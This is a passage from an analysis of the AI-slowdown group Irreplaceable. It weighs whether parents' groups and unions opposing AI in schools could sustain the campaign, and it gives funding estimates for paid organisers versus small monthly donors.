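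Parents are organised too. In November an alliance of parents' groups held rallies in seven cities against Google's AI in schools, as Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reported. About a week earlier, Google had said it would turn the tools off for schools unless administrators turned them on. Some New York parents want a two-year pause on generative AI in the city's public schools.

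However, these groups want limits on office software and classroom chatbots, and the "pause" parents want doesn't cover the training of more powerful models. The campaign for a slowdown therefore lacks the groups most likely to last, and still depends on donors it won't name. Irreplaceable will have to win these groups over to the slowdown when it assembles its coalition, which it plans to do in 2027. The movement could probably survive the loss of its first backers if unions and parents' groups spend their own money and their members' time on the slowdown, but probably not if they only add their names to a list of supporters.

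Irreplaceable could also usefully publish how many small monthly donors it has, and how many campuses held a second event after their paid organiser had moved on. Nine organisers at $2,000 a week each cost about $940,000 a year, which 7,800 people could cover by giving $10 a month.

Members who pay for a movement will expect to control it, though, and they could vote to drop its demand for a slowdown. Founders who want the movement to continue after their funding ends have to accept that risk, and they can reduce it only by persuading members that the danger is real. The best sign of success would be a union or a parents' association that had already won its own demands and still came out to protest against a dangerous model.
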